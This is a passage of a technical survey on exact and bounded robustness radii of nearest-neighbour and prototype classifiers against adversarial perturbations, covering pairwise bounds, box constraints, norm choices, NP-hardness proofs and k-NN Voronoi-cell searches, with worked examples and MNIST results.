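In the main comparison, the exact computation took about 178 seconds for 100 correctly classified MNIST images, or 1.8 seconds each, on a machine with one graphics processor. The table gives the average radius each method found for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format. A smaller upper bound means a better attack.

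| Method for 1-NN | Kind of result | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Seconds per MNIST image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise bound | lower bound | 1.370 | 1.073 | 1.0 |
| All programs, with screening | exact | 1.491 | 1.128 | 1.8 |
| Programs for the ten closest wrong-class images | upper bound | 1.491 | 1.128 | 1.1 |
| Program for the closest wrong-class image only | upper bound | 1.530 | 1.142 | 0.4 |
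| Attack on a smoothed copy of the classifier | upper bound | 1.616 | 1.264 | 1.6 |
| Straight move towards a nearby wrong-class image | upper bound | 1.851 | 1.446 | 1.5 |
| Straight move towards the average of another class | upper bound | 4.561 | 4.179 | 0.4 |

The straight-line attack overstates the average MNIST radius by 24%. Repeating it with ten different targets and keeping the best result lowers the average only to 1.755 and takes 5.1 seconds per image, almost three times as long as the exact computation. Solving the ten closest programs gives the exact average to three decimal places. Most of the remaining work in the exact method is proving that no smaller perturbation exists.

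The average pairwise bound is 92% of the average exact radius on MNIST and 95% on Fashion-MNIST. This is closer than one would expect from the gatepost example, given how many bisectors can meet at the optimal point.

*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) describes a similar method by Yang and colleagues as fairly efficient for 1-NN in principle, but too computationally demanding on real-world data because there are many high-dimensional programs to solve. The times in the table show that screening removes much of this difficulty for a training set the size of MNIST. For much larger training sets, calculating and sorting the distances takes longer, and the number of programs left after screening may differ.

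### Keeping the pixels between black and white

The nearest point beyond a bisector may not be an image at all. Take an image with two pixels, both black, so that the input is (0, 0). Let the right-class prototype be (0.6, 0) and the wrong-class one (0, 0.8). The distances are 0.6 and 0.8, the prototypes are exactly 1 apart, and the formula gives

(0.64 − 0.36)/2 = 0.14.

The shortest move ends at (−0.084, 0.112), which would give the first pixel a negative value. With the box constraint, the adversary has to leave that pixel at 0 and brighten the second one to 0.175, where both prototypes are 0.625 away. The exact radius is therefore 0.14 in the whole plane and a quarter larger, 0.175, in the unit square.

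For a single pair of prototypes, the boxed radius is almost as easy to compute as the plain one. The input moves in the direction from w_i to w_j, and each pixel stops when it reaches 0 or 1 while the others continue. The radius is the distance from the original input to the first point reached on the bisector. Sorting the pixels by when they stop makes it possible to find this point in time that grows like d log d for d pixels. In the quadratic programs, the box adds only two linear conditions per pixel.

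Voráček and Hein added this constraint, which neither Saralajew and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues had used. They used the plain radius to decide when the extra work was necessary. The plain radius is a lower bound on the boxed one, so if a pair's plain radius already exceeds the smallest boxed radius found so far, they can skip that pair.

The constraint is likely to matter on MNIST because most of an image is black background. A direction that separates two prototypes will often require making some of those black pixels even darker.

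### Tightness and speed on trained prototypes

Voráček and Hein measured all these bounds on their PNPC for MNIST, which has 400 prototypes for each digit. The average over the test images was 0.39 for the half-gap, 1.86 for the pairwise bound, 1.96 for the pairwise bound with the box constraint, and 1.99 for the exact radius with the box constraint. The pairwise bound averages 93% of the exact radius without the box and 98% with it. Part of the difference between 1.86 and 1.99 arises because the box restricts the adversary, so the pairwise bound must be even closer to the exact radius computed without the box.

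The change is just as large for a classifier that someone else had already trained and certified. Saralajew and colleagues used the half-gap to certify 34.4% of MNIST test images for their GLVQ model at radius 1.58. Voráček and Hein computed the exact radii for the same model and found that 67.1% of the images were robust. The half-gap was too weak to certify almost a third of the test set, even though the model was robust on those images.

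The half-gap can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. The PNPC's average half-gap is 0.39, so at most about a quarter of its test images can have a half-gap of 1.58 or more, compared with 34.4% for GLVQ. Yet the PNPC does better than GLVQ by exact radii, at 73.0% against 67.1%. GTLVQ's lead over GLVQ also rests on half-gaps, so it may not hold for exact radii. The exact method doesn't carry over directly to GTLVQ, because the points equally far from two subspaces generally form a curved surface.

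On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the correction is much smaller. Saralajew and colleagues' GLVQ model had a certified robust accuracy of 38.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and computing the radius exactly raises this to 41.5%. At such a small radius, the half-gap is already enough to certify most of the robust images.

The full pairwise bound requires considering every pair of a right-class and a wrong-class prototype, which for the PNPC is 400 × 3,600, or 1.44 million pairs per image. Voráček and Hein start with a faster version that uses only the right-class prototype closest to the input and takes the minimum over the wrong-class ones. This is still a valid lower bound, because it replaces a maximum with one of its candidates, which can't be larger. It is also never smaller than the half-gap, since each of its terms is a half-gap multiplied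 by a factor of at least 1. Like the half-gap, it takes only one pass over the prototypes to compute.

Their procedure for an exact radius has three stages:

1. Compute the cheap bound and apply the test for exactness. If the closest point on the bisector is already an adversarial example, stop.
2. Otherwise solve the quadratic program for the wrong-class prototype that determined the bound. Its answer is an upper bound on the exact radius.
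3. Go through the other wrong-class prototypes and solve a program only where the cheap bound is smaller than the best answer so far. Abandon a program as soon as its dual value shows that it can't improve on that answer.

On the PNPC, the first-stage test settled 32.6% of the correctly classified MNIST images. The rest required 11,630 programs, an average of 1.77 per image out of a possible 3,600 per image. For the GLVQ model on CIFAR-10, with 128 prototypes per class, the test settled 73.0%, and the others needed an average of 1.35 programs each. The test may have settled a larger share there partly because the model has fewer right-class prototypes, and the test can fail on any of them.

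An exact certificate took 0.49 seconds per image on MNIST and 0.25 seconds on CIFAR-10. The lower bounds with the box constraint took 33 seconds for all 10,000 MNIST test images, about 3 milliseconds each. An even faster calculation takes under two seconds and certifies 67% of the images at radius 1.58, compared with 73.0% for the exact method. The last six percentage points therefore take up nearly all the computing time, which is worthwhile when reporting a result once but hardly so when the bound has to be recalculated at every training step.

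### The same geometry in counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would have changed the outcome, such as the least extra income that would have got a rejected applicant a loan. For an input that a nearest-prototype classifier labels correctly, this is also a minimal adversarial perturbation, so research on explanations has led to the same programs. *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models* (2019) proposed convex programs to find these changes, and *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* recommends solving one for each prototype of the desired class and keeping the smallest change found.

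*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) treats ties more carefully. In its two-class version, a tie always goes to the positive class. The negative region therefore excludes its boundary, so an input with a positive label has no single closest counterfactual. The paper's algorithm finds the nearest boundary point with a quadratic program and then takes a small step into the negative region. This problem doesn't arise for the exact radius as defined here, because a tie counts as a changed label.

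Considering only a single pair of prototypes can give the wrong answer. In *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering*, Fawley and de Amorim (2026) look for the smallest change that would move a point into a chosen cluster under k-means, which assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. An earlier method moved the point just across the bisector between its own centre and the target centre, but with more than two clusters the point may end up in a third one. Fawley and de Amorim instead project the point onto the target's whole Voronoi cell. This requires comparing the target centre with every other centre, whereas a robustness certificate can ignore the borders between wrong-class prototypes.

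They also allow some features to have more weight than others in the distance. As long as all centres share the same weights, the squared terms still cancel and the borders stay flat. To avoid unrealistic answers, they keep each feature within the range seen in the data, just as the box constraint does for images. They then shrink the target cell towards its centre as far as possible without losing any of the cluster's observed members. The counterfactual therefore tends to lie some way inside the cell, where a small error in the data is less likely to undo the change.

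In April 2026, Kaden, Reuss and Villmann proposed formulas that avoid optimization, in *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers*. One projects the input onto the bisector between its closest prototype and the closest prototype of the desired class. Another moves the input straight towards that second prototype until it reaches the bisector. Both take a single calculation, but Kaden and colleagues point out that one still has to check the resulting label, because the formulas ignore the other prototypes. In the example with right-class prototypes at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the projection ends at (0.6, −0.3) or its mirror image (0.6, 0.3), and the classifier still gives both points the original label.

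## What happens with other distances and other norms?

The last section used Euclidean distance both as the decision distance and as the threat norm. Voráček and Hein worked out how hard the calculation is for all nine combinations of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ in these two roles. The table below covers a single pair of prototypes, one from the right class and one from a wrong class, with no box constraint. It shows how the time needed to find the shortest move across their bisector grows with the number of coordinates, d.

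| Decision distance | ℓ1 threat | ℓ2 threat | ℓ∞ threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | d log d |
| ℓ2 | d | d | d |
| ℓ∞ | d | d log d | d |

The exact radius depends on all the prototypes. The next table covers the problem of computing this radius when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

| Decision distance | ℓ1 threat | ℓ2 threat | ℓ∞ threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
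| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The entries match the proofs in the paper's appendix, but one sentence in the proof for ℓ∞ decisions and an ℓ1 threat could mislead a programmer. The proof shows that the adversary needs to change only one coordinate, but then takes the largest of the single-coordinate answers. It should take the smallest, because an adversary would choose the coordinate that needs the smallest change.

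Euclidean decisions are easy in every column because Euclidean bisectors are flat. Bisectors for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are usually not flat. The unit balls of these norms have flat faces and corners (in the plane, a diamond and a square), and the bisector for such a norm generally consists of many flat pieces joined at angles, as *Polyhedral combinatorics of bisectors* (2023) explains. If the two points differ in every coordinate, the number of pieces for ℓ∞ grows at most like d², according to *On the Computational Complexity of Linear Discrepancy* (2020).

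### Euclidean decisions under any threat norm

Recall that for a Euclidean classifier, a move δ reaches the bisector between w_i and w_j when

δ·(w_j − w_i) ≥ (b² − a²)/2,

where a and b are the input's distances to the two prototypes. This condition holds however we measure the size of δ. To find the smallest δ in the norm ℓq, we use Hölder's inequality, which states that for any vector v

δ·v ≤ ‖δ‖_q ‖v‖_q′, where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1.

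The norm ℓq′ is the dual of ℓq. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own. For every v, some δ of each size makes the two sides equal, so the distance from the input to the bisector is exactly

(b² − a²) / (2‖w_j − w_i‖_q′).

Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the right-class prototype at (0.5, 0) and the wrong-class prototype at (3.5, 4). Then a² is 0.25, b² is 28.25, and half their difference is 14. The vector from one prototype to the other is (3, 4), whose ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 7, 5 and 4.

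| Threat norm | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Distance to the bisector | Shortest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 3.5 | (0, 3.5) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2.8 | (1.68, 2.24) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 2 | (2, 2) |

The ℓ1 adversary puts the whole change into the coordinate where the prototypes differ most, while the ℓ∞ adversary changes every coordinate by the same amount. In images, the box constraint limits the ℓ1 strategy because a pixel can't change by more than 1. Once the best pixel is fully black or white, the adversary has to move on to the next best. For the PNPC on MNIST, Voráček and Hein found average pairwise bounds of 11.77 in ℓ1 and 0.16 in ℓ∞ with the box constraint. An ℓ1 change of 11.77 must involve at least 12 pixels.

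With several prototypes per class, changing the norm changes only the quantity to minimize. The conditions for reaching a wrong-class cell are the same linear inequalities as before. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the quadratic program becomes a linear program for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms. For ℓ∞, one minimizes a number t subject to −t ≤ δ_l ≤ t for every coordinate l. For ℓ1, one gives each coordinate its own limit t_l and minimizes the sum of the limits.

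On the PNPC, the test showed that the pairwise bound was already exact for 43.8% of the correctly classified images under ℓ1 and 21.3% under ℓ∞. The remaining images needed an average of 1.86 linear programs for ℓ1 and 2.75 for ℓ∞. The whole computation took 0.54 seconds per image for ℓ1, 1.3 for ℓ∞ and 0.49 for ℓ2.

The box constraint can also explain an apparent contradiction between two results for 1-NN on MNIST. Wang and colleagues computed that 72.9% of test images are robust to ℓ∞ changes of size 0.1, while Voráček and Hein certified 78.3%. Wang and colleagues left out the box constraint, which gave their adversary more freedom. The two set-ups must also have differed in some other way, because their clean accuracies were 96.6% and 96.9%, but that difference is too small to account for the gap.

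### Euclidean distance with a learned matrix

Bisectors stay flat when a classifier uses a Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of (x − w)ᵀM(x − w) for some matrix M. All prototypes have to share the same M. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) studies how to certify nearest-neighbour classifiers of this kind, and GMLVQ is the case M = QᵀQ. The squared terms cancel as before, and the distance to the bisector becomes

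(b² − a²) / (2‖M(w_j − w_i)‖_q′),

with a and b now measured in the learned distance.

This gives GMLVQ a radius in pixels directly. Suppose Q stretches the first coordinate tenfold and leaves the second unchanged. With the input at (0, 0), the right-class prototype at (0, −1) and the wrong-class prototype at (0, 2), the half-gap is 0.5 in the learned distance. If we know only that a one-unit move can change the learned distance by up to 10, we can certify a Euclidean radius of 0.05. The formula gives 0.5, which is correct because the prototypes differ only in the coordinate that Q doesn't stretch.

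### ℓ∞ decisions

If the classifier uses the ℓ∞ distance, the distance to a prototype is the largest difference in any single coordinate. Suppose the input is at distance a from the correct-class prototype w_i and at a larger distance b from w_j. The best ℓ∞ attack shifts every coordinate by the same amount ε, in the direction from w_i to w_j.

This move reduces the distance to w_j from b to b − ε. Some coordinates of the input may already lie on w_j's side of w_i. Let c be the largest such displacement, so that this coordinate ends up c + ε away from w_i. The two distances are equal when

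ε = (b − c)/2.

Voráček and Hein's closed form reduces to this expression when the right-class prototype is closer. Since c is never larger than a, the radius is at least the half-gap, (b − a)/2. For example, suppose the input is at (0, 0), w_i at (1, −0.5) and w_j at (3, 2). Then a is 1 and b is 3, so the half-gap is 1. In the first coordinate, which determines a, the input lies on the side of w_i away from w_j, so that coordinate doesn't count towards c. The second coordinate does, and c is 0.5. The radius is therefore 1.25, and at (1.25, 1.25) both prototypes are 1.75 away.

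*On the Computational Complexity of Linear Discrepancy* notes that two points sharing a coordinate can be equally far from every point in a whole region. For an input at (0, 0), a right-class prototype at (1, 0) and a wrong-class prototype at (2, 0), the Euclidean radius is 1.5. The ℓ∞ radius is only 1, because the point (1, 1) is one unit from both prototypes in that norm. Voráček and Hein use this arrangement in their appendix and give 1.5 for every norm, which is wrong for ℓ∞ in two or more dimensions.

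A coordinate that the two prototypes share should count towards c with the full difference between the input and the prototypes. The printed formula counts it as zero, under the usual convention that the sign of zero is zero. This is correct for a background pixel that is black in the input and both prototypes, but if the input has a stray mark there, the formula can certify too large a radius. In the example, moving the input to (0, 0.5) lowers the true radius to 0.75, while the formula gives 1.

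The pairwise bound improves little on the half-gap in practice. For an ℓ∞ classifier on MNIST, Voráček and Hein report average bounds of 0.3545 for the half-gap, 0.3560 for the pairwise bound, and 0.3616 for the pairwise bound with the box constraint. The total gain is 2%, whereas for the Euclidean PNPC the pairwise bound was almost five times the half-gap. The gain for each pair is at most (a − c)/2. Among the 784 pixels, one on w_j's side probably often differs from w_i almost as much as the most different pixel does, which would make this limit small.

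The half-gap was nearly tight, although the first tests made it look looser. Saralajew and colleagues certified 79.4% of the MNIST test images for their ℓ∞ GLVQ model at radius 0.3, while 83.6% survived their attack, which left 4.2 percentage points undecided. Voráček and Hein's better bounds raised the certified share to 80.8%, and AutoAttack lowered the surviving share to 81.0%. Most of the 4.2-point difference therefore came from the weak first attack. At radius 0.4, the certified share is 61.3% and the surviving share is 62.9%, so the better bounds leave few images undecided even though the exact problem is NP-hard.

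### How prototypes can encode 3-SAT

An ℓ∞ distance is at least 2 when at least one coordinate differs by 2 or more, so an adversary can get far from one right-class prototype by changing any single coordinate enough. To change the label, the adversary has to get far from every right-class prototype. A 3-SAT formula has the same structure because every clause must hold, and any one of a clause's three literals can satisfy it.

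Voráček and Hein turn any such formula into a set of prototypes. They use one coordinate per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false, plus one extra coordinate. Each clause becomes a right-class prototype. Its coordinates are −1 for each variable that appears unnegated in the clause, 2 for each negated variable, and 0 elsewhere. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes (−1, −1, 2, 0). The only wrong-class prototype has 3 in the extra coordinate and 0 elsewhere.

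Every point in the box is at least 2 from the wrong-class prototype, because the point's extra coordinate is at most 1. It is also at most 2 from each right-class prototype. The label can therefore change only at a point exactly 2 away from all the right-class prototypes. For (−1, −1, 2, 0), this requires the first coordinate to be 1, the second to be 1, or the third to be 0, which is the condition for the clause to be true. An adversarial example exists only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. So even deciding whether one exists is as hard as 3-SAT, whichever norm is used to measure its size.

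The proof depends on the box, because without it the adversary could always move the input onto the wrong-class prototype. The prototypes in the construction lie outside the box, so the proof doesn't directly cover classifiers whose prototypes are valid images, such as 1-NN.

For an ℓ∞ threat, a small change removes both restrictions. If the input is ½ in every coordinate, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around it is the unit box, so its exact radius is at most ½ only if the formula has a solution. One can then shrink the whole arrangement until the prototypes' coordinates lie between 0 and 1. This doesn't work for ℓ1 and ℓ2 threats, because their balls are not cubes.

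### ℓ1 decisions and the knapsack problem

When the classifier compares distances in the ℓ1 norm, the problem is NP-hard for ℓ1 and ℓ2 threats, even with a single pair of prototypes. The proof is a reduction from the knapsack problem, which asks whether some set of items has a total weight of at most W and a total value of at least P.

Consider an ℓ1 threat and put the input at zero. Each item becomes a coordinate. The wrong-class prototype's value there is the item's weight, and the right-class prototype's value is slightly smaller, by an amount proportional to the item's value. (In the printed proof, the right-class prototype is the one called v, although the text introduces the letters the other way round.)

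As the input moves along this coordinate, it first approaches both prototypes equally, so the adversary gains nothing. It then crosses the short stretch between the prototypes, moving closer to the wrong-class prototype and away from the right-class one. Moving further brings no more gain. The adversary therefore has to move the input by roughly the item's weight to gain the item's value, and stopping halfway gains nothing.

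Two extra coordinates give the right-class prototype an initial distance advantage that corresponds to the target P. The prototypes differ in these coordinates only beyond the adversary's budget, so the adversary can't reduce the advantage by changing them. An adversary with budget W can change the label exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. For an ℓ2 threat, the construction uses the square roots of the weights, because the ℓ2 norm adds up squares.

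Knapsack problems are hard only when the numbers are large, because a standard method solves them in time proportional to the number of items times the weight limit. The reduction therefore doesn't rule out a practical algorithm for prototypes whose pixels take only 256 values.

An ℓ∞ adversary can move every coordinate independently by up to ε. Its best strategy is to move each coordinate as far as it can towards the wrong-class prototype, stopping if it reaches the prototype's value. This move is optimal against every right-class prototype simultaneously, so the pairwise bound is the exact radius. Each coordinate stays between its original value and the prototype's, so the box constraint makes no difference if the prototype is a valid image.

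### Converting a margin from one norm to another

For combinations without a direct method, one can still convert the half-gap. If a classifier uses the decision distance ℓp and an input has half-gap m, Saralajew and colleagues note that any change that alters the label has an ℓq size of at least

- m, if q ≤ p
- n^(1/q − 1/p) × m, if q > p

where n is the number of coordinates. For 784 pixels, going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ divides the radius by 28, as does going from ℓ1 to ℓ2. Going from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ divides it by 784. To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, a Euclidean classifier would need a half-gap of 2.8.

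Converting Euclidean certificates to ℓ∞ certificates can greatly understate a model's robustness. With this conversion, Saralajew and colleagues could certify only 2.9% of MNIST test images for their Euclidean GLVQ model at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Voráček and Hein later computed the exact ℓ∞ radii and found that 80.9% were robust. For GTLVQ, the conversion certified no images, although 86% survived an attack. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, where the conversion certified 25.5% of images for GLVQ and the exact figure is 35.2%.

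Part of the loss comes from the half-gap, which is already a loose bound for Euclidean classifiers. The rest comes from the factor of 28, which is exact only when the two prototypes differ by the same amount in every pixel. By the dual-norm formula, the ℓ∞ distance to a bisector equals the ℓ2 distance multiplied by ‖v‖₂/‖v‖₁, where v = w_j − w_i. If the prototypes differ equally in 196 pixels and are identical in the rest, the ℓ∞ distance is 1/14 of the ℓ2 distance instead of 1/28. On the PNPC, the average half-gap of 0.39 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.014, less than a tenth of the 0.16 that the pairwise bound gives.

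Converting a certified radius from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 or ℓ1 requires no division, but the resulting radius is still small. If the prototypes are valid images, an ℓ∞ half-gap is at most 0.5, so this method cannot certify an ℓ2 radius above 0.5.

### One classifier against three norms

An adversary may be able to choose the norm as well as the change. Croce and Hein (2019) studied this threat for neural networks in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. On MNIST, they allowed any change with an ℓ1 size of up to 1, an ℓ2 size of up to 0.3 or an ℓ∞ size of up to 0.1. These changes form the union of three balls, none of which contains another. For normally trained networks, none of the adversarial examples from their ℓ1 attack fell inside the ℓ∞ ball, and none from their ℓ∞ attack fell inside the ℓ1 ball.

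A Euclidean prototype classifier can be checked exactly against this union by computing the three exact radii for each test image and comparing each radius with its limit. An image is safe only if it passes all three comparisons, and the share of test images that do so is the exact robust accuracy against the union. The three separate accuracies do not determine this share. If each is 90%, the share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how much the three sets of failures overlap.

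Because ℓ2 lies between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, certificates for those two norms also guarantee some ℓ2 radius without a separate computation. Suppose a 784-pixel image is safe inside the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. Without further information about the boundary, Croce and Hein's formula guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.105. If the boundary is a single flat bisector, the guaranteed radius rises to 0.316. A flat boundary that misses both balls also misses every line segment between them, and 0.316 is the radius of the largest ℓ2 ball in this bigger region.

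In the dual-norm formula for prototypes, the distances r₁, r₂ and r∞ to one bisector differ only in their denominators, which are ‖v‖∞, ‖v‖₂ and ‖v‖₁ respectively. Since ‖v‖₂² is never larger than ‖v‖₁‖v‖∞, r₂ is at least √(r₁ × r∞), which here is √0.1, or about 0.316. The ℓ2 limit of 0.3 is therefore redundant for a single bisector.

With two right-class prototypes it may not be. Suppose that, to reach the wrong class, the adversary has to raise one particular pixel by at least 0.1 and the sum of all pixels by at least 1. The ℓ∞ radius is then 0.1 and the ℓ1 radius is 1. The adversary can meet both conditions by raising that pixel by 0.1 and spreading the remaining 0.9 evenly over the other 783. This change has an ℓ2 size of only 0.105.

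## What changes when several neighbours vote?

In the last two sections, an input's label changed as soon as a single wrong-class point became the closest. Under the k-nearest-neighbour rule, the adversary has to win a vote. With two classes and an odd k, this requires m = (k + 1)/2 wrong-class points among the k nearest. Barceló and colleagues leave out even values of k because votes could then tie across whole regions. For example, if k is 2 and one class occupies the odd numbers on a line and the other the even numbers, every vote is a tie.

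Suppose class A has points at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, class B has points at 4 and 7, and the input is at 0. Under 1-NN, the label changes at 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4. Under 3-NN, an input at 2.5 still has two A points among its three nearest neighbours. Class B wins only if both its points are among the three, so the point at 7 must be at least as close as the point at 0, the second-closest A point. That happens at 3.5, so voting enlarges the exact radius from 2.5 to 3.5. But if class A had only the point at 0, the two B points would win every 3-NN vote, and the input would be misclassified even before it moved.

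### Voronoi cells for sets of points

An order-k Voronoi cell is the region where the k nearest points are the same set. The example has three order-3 cells. The three nearest points are −1, 0 and 1 up to 1.5, then 0, 1 and 4 between 1.5 and 3.5, and 1, 4 and 7 beyond 3.5. Crossing a wall between cells swaps one point for another. At 1.5, 4 replaces −1, but class A still has two of the three votes, so the label changes only at the second wall, 3.5.

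With Euclidean distance, these cells are convex and have flat walls, like ordinary Voronoi cells. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* that, with n training points, at most k(n − k) linear conditions describe each cell, each comparing a point in the set with a point outside it. The quadratic programs for 1-NN therefore still work, with one program for every cell that has the wrong label.

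The difficulty is the number of cells. MNIST's 60,000 training images form 60,000 sets of one image, 36 trillion sets of three and about 3 × 10³⁷ sets of nine. Many of these sets have empty cells. For example, the five points on the line form ten sets of three, but only three of those sets are ever the nearest three. An algorithm that goes through the sets one by one still has to find out which cells are empty.

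Wang and colleagues set up the programs slightly differently. Each program specifies m wrong-class points that must win the vote and m − 1 right-class points that may be closer to the input. The specified wrong-class points must be at least as close as every other right-class point. When the only classes are the digits 0 and 8, with just under 6,000 training images of each, 1-NN needs at most one program per wrong-class image, while 3-NN needs about 100 billion.

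### Lower bounds without any programs

The triangle inequality also gives a half-gap certificate for voting. Let d⁺ be the distance from the input to its m-th closest right-class point, and d⁻ the distance to its m-th closest wrong-class point. After a move of size r, at least m right-class points are within d⁺ + r, and fewer than m wrong-class points are closer than d⁻ − r. The right class therefore keeps its majority as long as d⁺ + r < d⁻ − r, so the certified radius is again (d⁻ − d⁺)/2. In the example, the second-closest A point is 1 away and the second-closest B point is 7 away, so the certified radius is 3.

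For Euclidean distance, Wang and colleagues get a better bound from the distances to the bisectors. For the input at 0, these are:

| | A at −1 | A at 0 | A at 1 | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| B at 7 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

For 3-NN, m is 2, so we take the second-largest distance in each row, which gives 2 and 3.5, and then the second smallest of these, which is 3.5. For 1-NN, we take the largest distance in each row, 2.5 and 4, and then the smaller of the two, 2.5. Both results equal the exact radius. In the notation of the earlier sections, the general bound is

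exact radius ≥ m-th smallest over j of the m-th largest over i of (b_j² − a_i²) / (2D_ij),

where i runs over the right-class points, j runs over the wrong-class points, and negative values count as zero.

This bound is valid because, for any wrong-class point that helps to win the vote, at most m − 1 right-class points can be closer to the moved input than that point is. The adversary can therefore avoid crossing the m − 1 most distant of the point's bisectors but has to cross the next one, so the input must move at least the m-th largest bisector distance. Winning the vote takes m wrong-class points, so the input must move at least the m-th smallest of these required distances, taken over all wrong-class points.

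As with 1-NN, this bound is never smaller than the half-gap. It also takes no longer to compute for large k than for small k, since nearly all the time is spent computing distances.

With more than two classes, Wang and colleagues treat all the wrong classes as one. The bound stays valid because m votes out of k always win, but it may be looser because the right class can sometimes win with fewer. With k = 5, for instance, two votes are enough if the other three go to three different classes.

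The ranking of distances does not depend on direction. Suppose the B point at 7 moves to −4, so the two B points are on opposite sides of class A. The second-largest bisector distance is now 2 for each of them, so the bound is 2. But no location has both B points among its three nearest neighbours, so 3-NN labels every input A and no move can change the label.

*Provably Robust Metric Learning* applies the same ranking to Mahalanobis distances, with 11 neighbours voting. The paper treats the exact radius as intractable at that k, so it reports two error rates for each radius, one from the certificate and one from an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted labels. The true rate lies between them.

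### How far apart the bounds are

To get upper bounds, Wang and colleagues used a greedy attack. It picks m wrong-class images with the same label and finds the shortest move that brings all of them at least as close as every right-class image. It then drops the conditions for m − 1 right-class images and solves for the shortest move again. Dropping a condition can shorten the move only if that condition had a positive weight in the first solution, so the attack chooses among those.

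In the line example, it takes a move of 4 to make both B points at least as close as every A point, because that is where the points at 7 and 1 are equally far away. Only the condition on the point at 1 requires a move that long. Without it, a move of 3.5 is enough, which is the exact radius. On real data, the attack tries only some of the possible combinations, so it may miss the best one.

The table shows average ℓ2 radii for 100 correctly classified test images of the digits 0 and 8.

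| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked bisectors (lower bound) | 2.268 | 2.230 | 2.201 | 2.193 | 2.183 |
| Greedy attack (upper bound) | 2.494 | 3.089 | 3.417 | 3.636 | 3.786 |
| Straight move towards a nearby wrong-class group (upper bound) | 2.894 | 3.718 | 3.903 | 4.085 | 4.173 |
| Straight move towards the average of the other class (upper bound) | 5.282 | 5.241 | 5.205 | 5.191 | 5.176 |

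The better upper bound is 10% above the lower bound at k = 1 and 73% above it at k = 9. Wang and colleagues call their bounds tight, which is fair for k = 1 but not for k = 9, where the average exact radius could be anywhere from 2.18 to 3.79.

The lower bound hardly changes because, as m grows, the m-th largest distance in each row falls while the m-th smallest of the results rises. The greedy attack's upper bound grows by half, but this doesn't prove that voting makes the classifier more robust. The number of combinations also grows with k, so the attack may just be finding worse solutions.

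### Searching the cells

Yang and colleagues proposed an exact search that solves one convex program for every cell with a different label. They ran it for 1-NN but found it too slow for 3-NN, so they searched at most 50 cells, those containing the 50 closest training points whose labels differed from the prediction. Because this search can skip the nearest cell with a different label, it gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

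A cell that contains a wrong-class training point doesn't always have the wrong label. The paper argues that it must, but this is true only for 1-NN. In the plane example from the first section, the stray triangle at (1, 2) has two circles among its three nearest points, counting itself, so 3-NN labels that location a circle. The program for such a cell doesn't produce an adversarial example, so an attack has to check the cell's label.

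Yang and colleagues tested the method on nine two-class datasets, measuring changes in ℓ∞. They scaled all features to lie between 0 and 1 and reduced images to 25 features. For 3-NN, their attack found smaller changes than three earlier attacks on every dataset. On the digits 1 and 7, its average change was 0.097, compared with 0.221 for the next best attack. For 1-NN, where they could also run the exact search, the shortcut's average change was at most 5% larger than the exact average.

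The shortcut was not as accurate for larger k. With k = 1, every cell contains its own training point, so a search that starts from training points can reach every cell. With k = 3, many cells, such as the one between 1.5 and 3.5 on the line, contain no training point, and the shortcut can never search them.

*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents GeoAdEx, an algorithm that instead searches outwards from the input. It starts in the input's cell and lists that cell's walls with their distances from the input. It then repeatedly removes the closest wall from the list. If the cell behind that wall has the same label and has not been visited, the algorithm adds that cell's walls to the list. If the cell has a different label, the search ends, and the distance to the wall is the exact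 radius.

On the line, the algorithm removes the wall at 1.5, finds that class A still has a majority behind it, and adds the wall at 3.5. It then removes that wall, finds that class B has the majority behind it, and returns 3.5. The algorithm removes walls in order of distance, so if it stops early, the distance to the last wall removed is a lower bound, because every point closer than that has the original label. Any adversarial example found by then gives an upper bound.

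Finding all the walls of a cell is slow in many dimensions. Neighbouring cells differ in one of their k points, and Sitawarin and colleagues proved that the new point must be an ordinary Voronoi neighbour of at least one of the k current points. Finding those neighbours is also slow, so in practice they considered only the 20 training points closest to each current point. For k = 3, this leaves at most 180 possible walls per cell, compared with about 45,000 in a full check of 15,000 training points.

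The restricted search can miss a wall, and with it a nearby cell that has the wrong label, so it no longer guarantees a lower bound. The upper bound stays valid because the algorithm uses the full set of conditions whenever it measures the distance to a wrong-label cell. Leaving some out could make the cell look closer than it is. All the published results for k above 1 come from this restricted version, so they include no certificates.

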